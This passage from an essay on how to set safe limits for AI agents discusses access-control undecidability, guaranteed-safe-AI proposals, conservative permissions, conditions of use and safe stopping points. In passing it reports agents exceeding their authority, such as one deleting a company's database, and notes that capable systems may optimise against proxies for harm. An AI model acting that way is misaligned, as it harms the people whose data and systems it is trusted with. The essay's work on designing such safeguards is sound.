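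They were writing about reward functions, before today's language agents. A current model would probably avoid the vase, because it has absorbed many of the implied terms from the text it has read, though Claude's invented homicide tip shows that it does not apply them reliably. The permission prompt and the reviewer model also have counterparts in contract law. An agent that asks the user about an unlisted action is renegotiating, and a reviewer model fills gaps as a court would, but within seconds and before the agent acts. On this comparison, we should expect any agent with a broad job to have a short list of firm limits and some way of settling the rest.

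### When nobody can tell whether a right will leak

A famous theorem seems to give the sceptic a stronger argument than practical difficulty. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. The cell $M[s, o]$ contains the rights that subject $s$ has over object $o$.

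A system also has a fixed set of commands that change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One might let the owner of a file share it:

$$\text{if } \mathit{own} \in M[a, f], \text{ then add } \mathit{read} \text{ to } M[b, f].$$

If $a$ is an agent and $b$ a subagent it has started, this command describes ordinary delegation. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. In practice, the person asking this question first removes the subjects they trust from the table, because an owner who is allowed to share a file could always "leak" it.

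Harrison and colleagues prove that no procedure answers this question correctly for every system and every starting table. They show how to build a table that imitates any given Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is at that square, the machine's internal state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right appears exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can answer the safety question for every table.

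The proof relies on commands that can keep creating subjects and giving them rights. Without creation, only finitely many tables are possible, so a procedure could in principle examine them all. That may still be infeasible in practice, because ten subjects, twenty objects and three rights allow more than $10^{180}$ tables.

Harrison and colleagues also give a procedure for deciding whether a leak is possible in systems where every command performs only one operation. In these systems, no command can both create an object and give someone rights over it. A new object therefore starts with an empty column, and because commands identify objects only by the rights attached to them, extra new objects don't change the answer. This leaves a limited number of cases to check. But the restriction rules out even the usual arrangement in which whoever creates a file owns it. Later researchers found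 more useful restrictions. The take-grant model, for example, uses a small, fixed set of rules for passing rights along. The time needed for an answer then grows only in proportion to the size of the system, even if users can create new objects without limit.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the main result still holds. They also proved it for a more natural version of the question, whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. Under the original definition, a right that someone removes and later restores counts as a leak.

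The theorem gives the sceptic only limited support. It shows that no single procedure can decide whether every system is safe, but Harrison and colleagues point out that someone may still prove a particular system safe. A designer can also choose a system that is easy to analyse. The sealed folder is trivial to analyse because the agent has nobody to pass a right to. An agent that can open accounts, issue access tokens and start subagents on a company network is closer to the difficult case, which is a good reason to withhold some of those powers.

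Undecidability also does not explain the losses agents have caused so far. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database had that power from the start, and discovering this did not require a proof. The theorem concerns only who can obtain a right, so it does not address mistakes an agent makes with rights it properly holds, such as sending the wrong email.

### The case for guaranteed safety

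*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that mathematics could make this feasible. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

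Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the sceptic that whoever writes the limits can cover events without foreseeing them, by using a world model broad enough to include them. They suggest modelling a person, who is too complicated to predict, as free to behave in any way within a wide set, and checking the specification against every behaviour in that set.

Some guarantees of this kind hold even on the open web. Suppose an agent shops from an account that contains £100, with no overdraft and no link to other accounts. It cannot spend more than £100 from the account, whatever it reads on websites and however badly it chooses. The owner can rely on this without knowing anything about fraud. But the guarantee only limits how much the agent spends from that account, and the agent might still sign its owner up to a two-year contract.

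They also allow for a world model that is wrong. If the chance of an error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a proof about $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

For a run of 1,000 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand gives a guarantee of only 37%. A 99% guarantee requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify such a figure for the behaviour of strangers.

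They respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine those assumptions. This seems right. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That argument may hold for an AI that schemes its way to power, but an agent can destroy a database with one request without understanding the consequences.

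The verifier is the part of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal most likely to benefit from better AI, because models can increasingly do the skilled work of finding proofs. The specification is harder, and they acknowledge that writing one becomes more difficult as a system's setting becomes more open-ended. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on what happens to the person who follows the advice. People also disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured substitute for harm may work well until a capable system starts to optimise against it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower targets, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

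The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has funded this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which has since changed course. ARIA (2025) says it abandoned the selection of a team for the machine-learning strand. It also widened the programme's toolkit, which had focused on the control of physical systems, to cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trial design as areas where organisations could use AI with quantitative assurances. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the focus since May 2026 has been on tools and cybersecurity, and in a funding call that closed in July, ARIA asked which security-critical systems people can verify today.

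The new direction is sensible, partly because specifications are most tractable for software. A program's behaviour has an exact meaning, so a verifier can check a property such as "nobody can log in without the right credentials". This work would improve the boundaries around agents, since a verified sandbox or proxy has fewer unknown flaws, but it would not define harm for what the agent does through the channels that remain open.

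### Leaving out more than necessary

A more modest reply gives up on finding the exact boundary between safe and harmful actions. If $G$ is the set of actions that are safe in some situation and $A$ is the set the agent may take, safety requires

$$A \subseteq G,$$

not $A = G$. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications of this kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Control engineers do the same when they assume the worst braking a car could have. The author of a sealed folder blocks all network traffic and never has to decide which messages would have been harmful.

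This argument is valid, and it refutes the claim that limits fail merely because nobody can list everything an agent might safely do. But the sceptic's third premise already allows for conservative lists. It concerns how much is lost by using them, which varies a great deal between tasks.

Leaving the last step to a person adds little work for the bug in auth.ts. The agent repairs a copy, and the developer reads the change and pushes it herself. On a company network, an agent could prepare changes to customer records in a copy of the database for an employee to apply. That works for five changes a day, but with five hundred the employee either holds up the work or starts approving changes without thinking. On the web, an agent could choose a flight and leave the payment to its user, which takes the user a minute. But an airline that wants an agent to rebook 200 stranded passengers overnight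 loses most of the benefit if each booking has to wait for a person.

Conservative limits therefore barely reduce an agent's usefulness when a person was going to check the result anyway, but reduce it a lot when the agent was meant to act unattended. Anyone who sells an agent on its ability to work alone will feel pressure to loosen the limits.

Forbidding more can also cause harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a general rule that a robot should disturb its surroundings as little as possible, which would protect the vase. They then suppose that the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and that the robot can't deliver the boxes in time without breaking the vase. Following the rule would then hurt the patients. In office work, the same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent isn't allowed to restart a failed server.

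Much of the demand for agents comes from people who don't want to spell out their tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues call it highly desirable for an agent to start with an underspecified request and fill in the rest as it works. A list that is safe because it permits only what the user specified removes that benefit.

### Writing conditions of use instead

Automated driving is an intermediate case. A driverless car constantly encounters unfamiliar people and unexpected events, but its engineers still set limits in advance by specifying the conditions it is designed to operate in, called its operational design domain.

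Those conditions specify only when operators may rely on the driving system, not how it should drive. The system has to deal with a mattress in the middle lane or a child behind a parked van, though the conditions list neither. The engineers ask under what conditions they have good evidence that the system copes, instead of asking what might happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how to combine such a domain with formal methods. The specification is a rulebook that ranks at least some of its rules, so that avoiding a cyclist can take priority over staying in lane. Monitors check during the drive whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which keeps only a core of the safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about the car's surroundings.

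A company could also write conditions of use for an agent. It might permit unattended work on a project only if a separate backup is less than a day old and no credential on the computer works on a live system. A harness could check both conditions before and during the run, and PocketOS would have failed both.

Evidence is harder to get for agents than for cars. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same domain. (For 95% confidence, the bound is about three in a million.) Even for cars, that estimate can stop holding if, for example, other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around automated cars. An agent's tasks may have little in common with one another, unlike miles driven on the same street, and the underlying model may change several times a year, so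 a record of successful runs is a weaker guide. There is also no sensor for some of the most important conditions, such as "nobody else depends on this folder".

### Is it always safe to stop?

Most of these arrangements assume that the system can do something safe when it meets a situation its limits don't cover. An agent can stop, just as a car can brake. In most of the incidents in which agents exceeded their authority, stopping beforehand would only have left a task unfinished.

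But stopping between two steps that belong together can do damage, as with the half-moved database. Suppose an agent is replacing the key that a company's shop uses to reach its payment provider, and a monitor halts it after it cancels the old key but before it installs the new one. The shop can't take payments until someone notices. An agent also causes problems if it stops after switching off an alarm for maintenance or paying 300 of 500 employees.

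The same result can occur without any harmful action. A rule that lets the agent cancel keys but not create them produces it, although that rule is stricter than one that allows both. Waiting for approval is also a form of stopping, and a prompt that appears at 2 a.m. may go unanswered until 9 a.m.

A safety filter avoids such positions by always keeping a fallback available. For many of an agent's tasks, this only requires doing the steps in a better order. The agent installs and tests the new key before it cancels the old one, so the shop keeps working throughout. Database transactions group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. A paused alarm can switch itself back on after an hour unless someone extends the pause. Where none of this is possible, the harness rather than the agent should reverse or finish the work, because a fault in the agent may be the reason for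 stopping.

Someone has to prepare these fallbacks for each kind of operation, and an open-ended agent will combine operations in ways that person did not consider. Some effects have no fallback. For example, the agent cannot undo a stranger's reading of a message, and it may be impossible to recover a payment to a fraudster. The last safe point to stop is just before the agent takes such an action.
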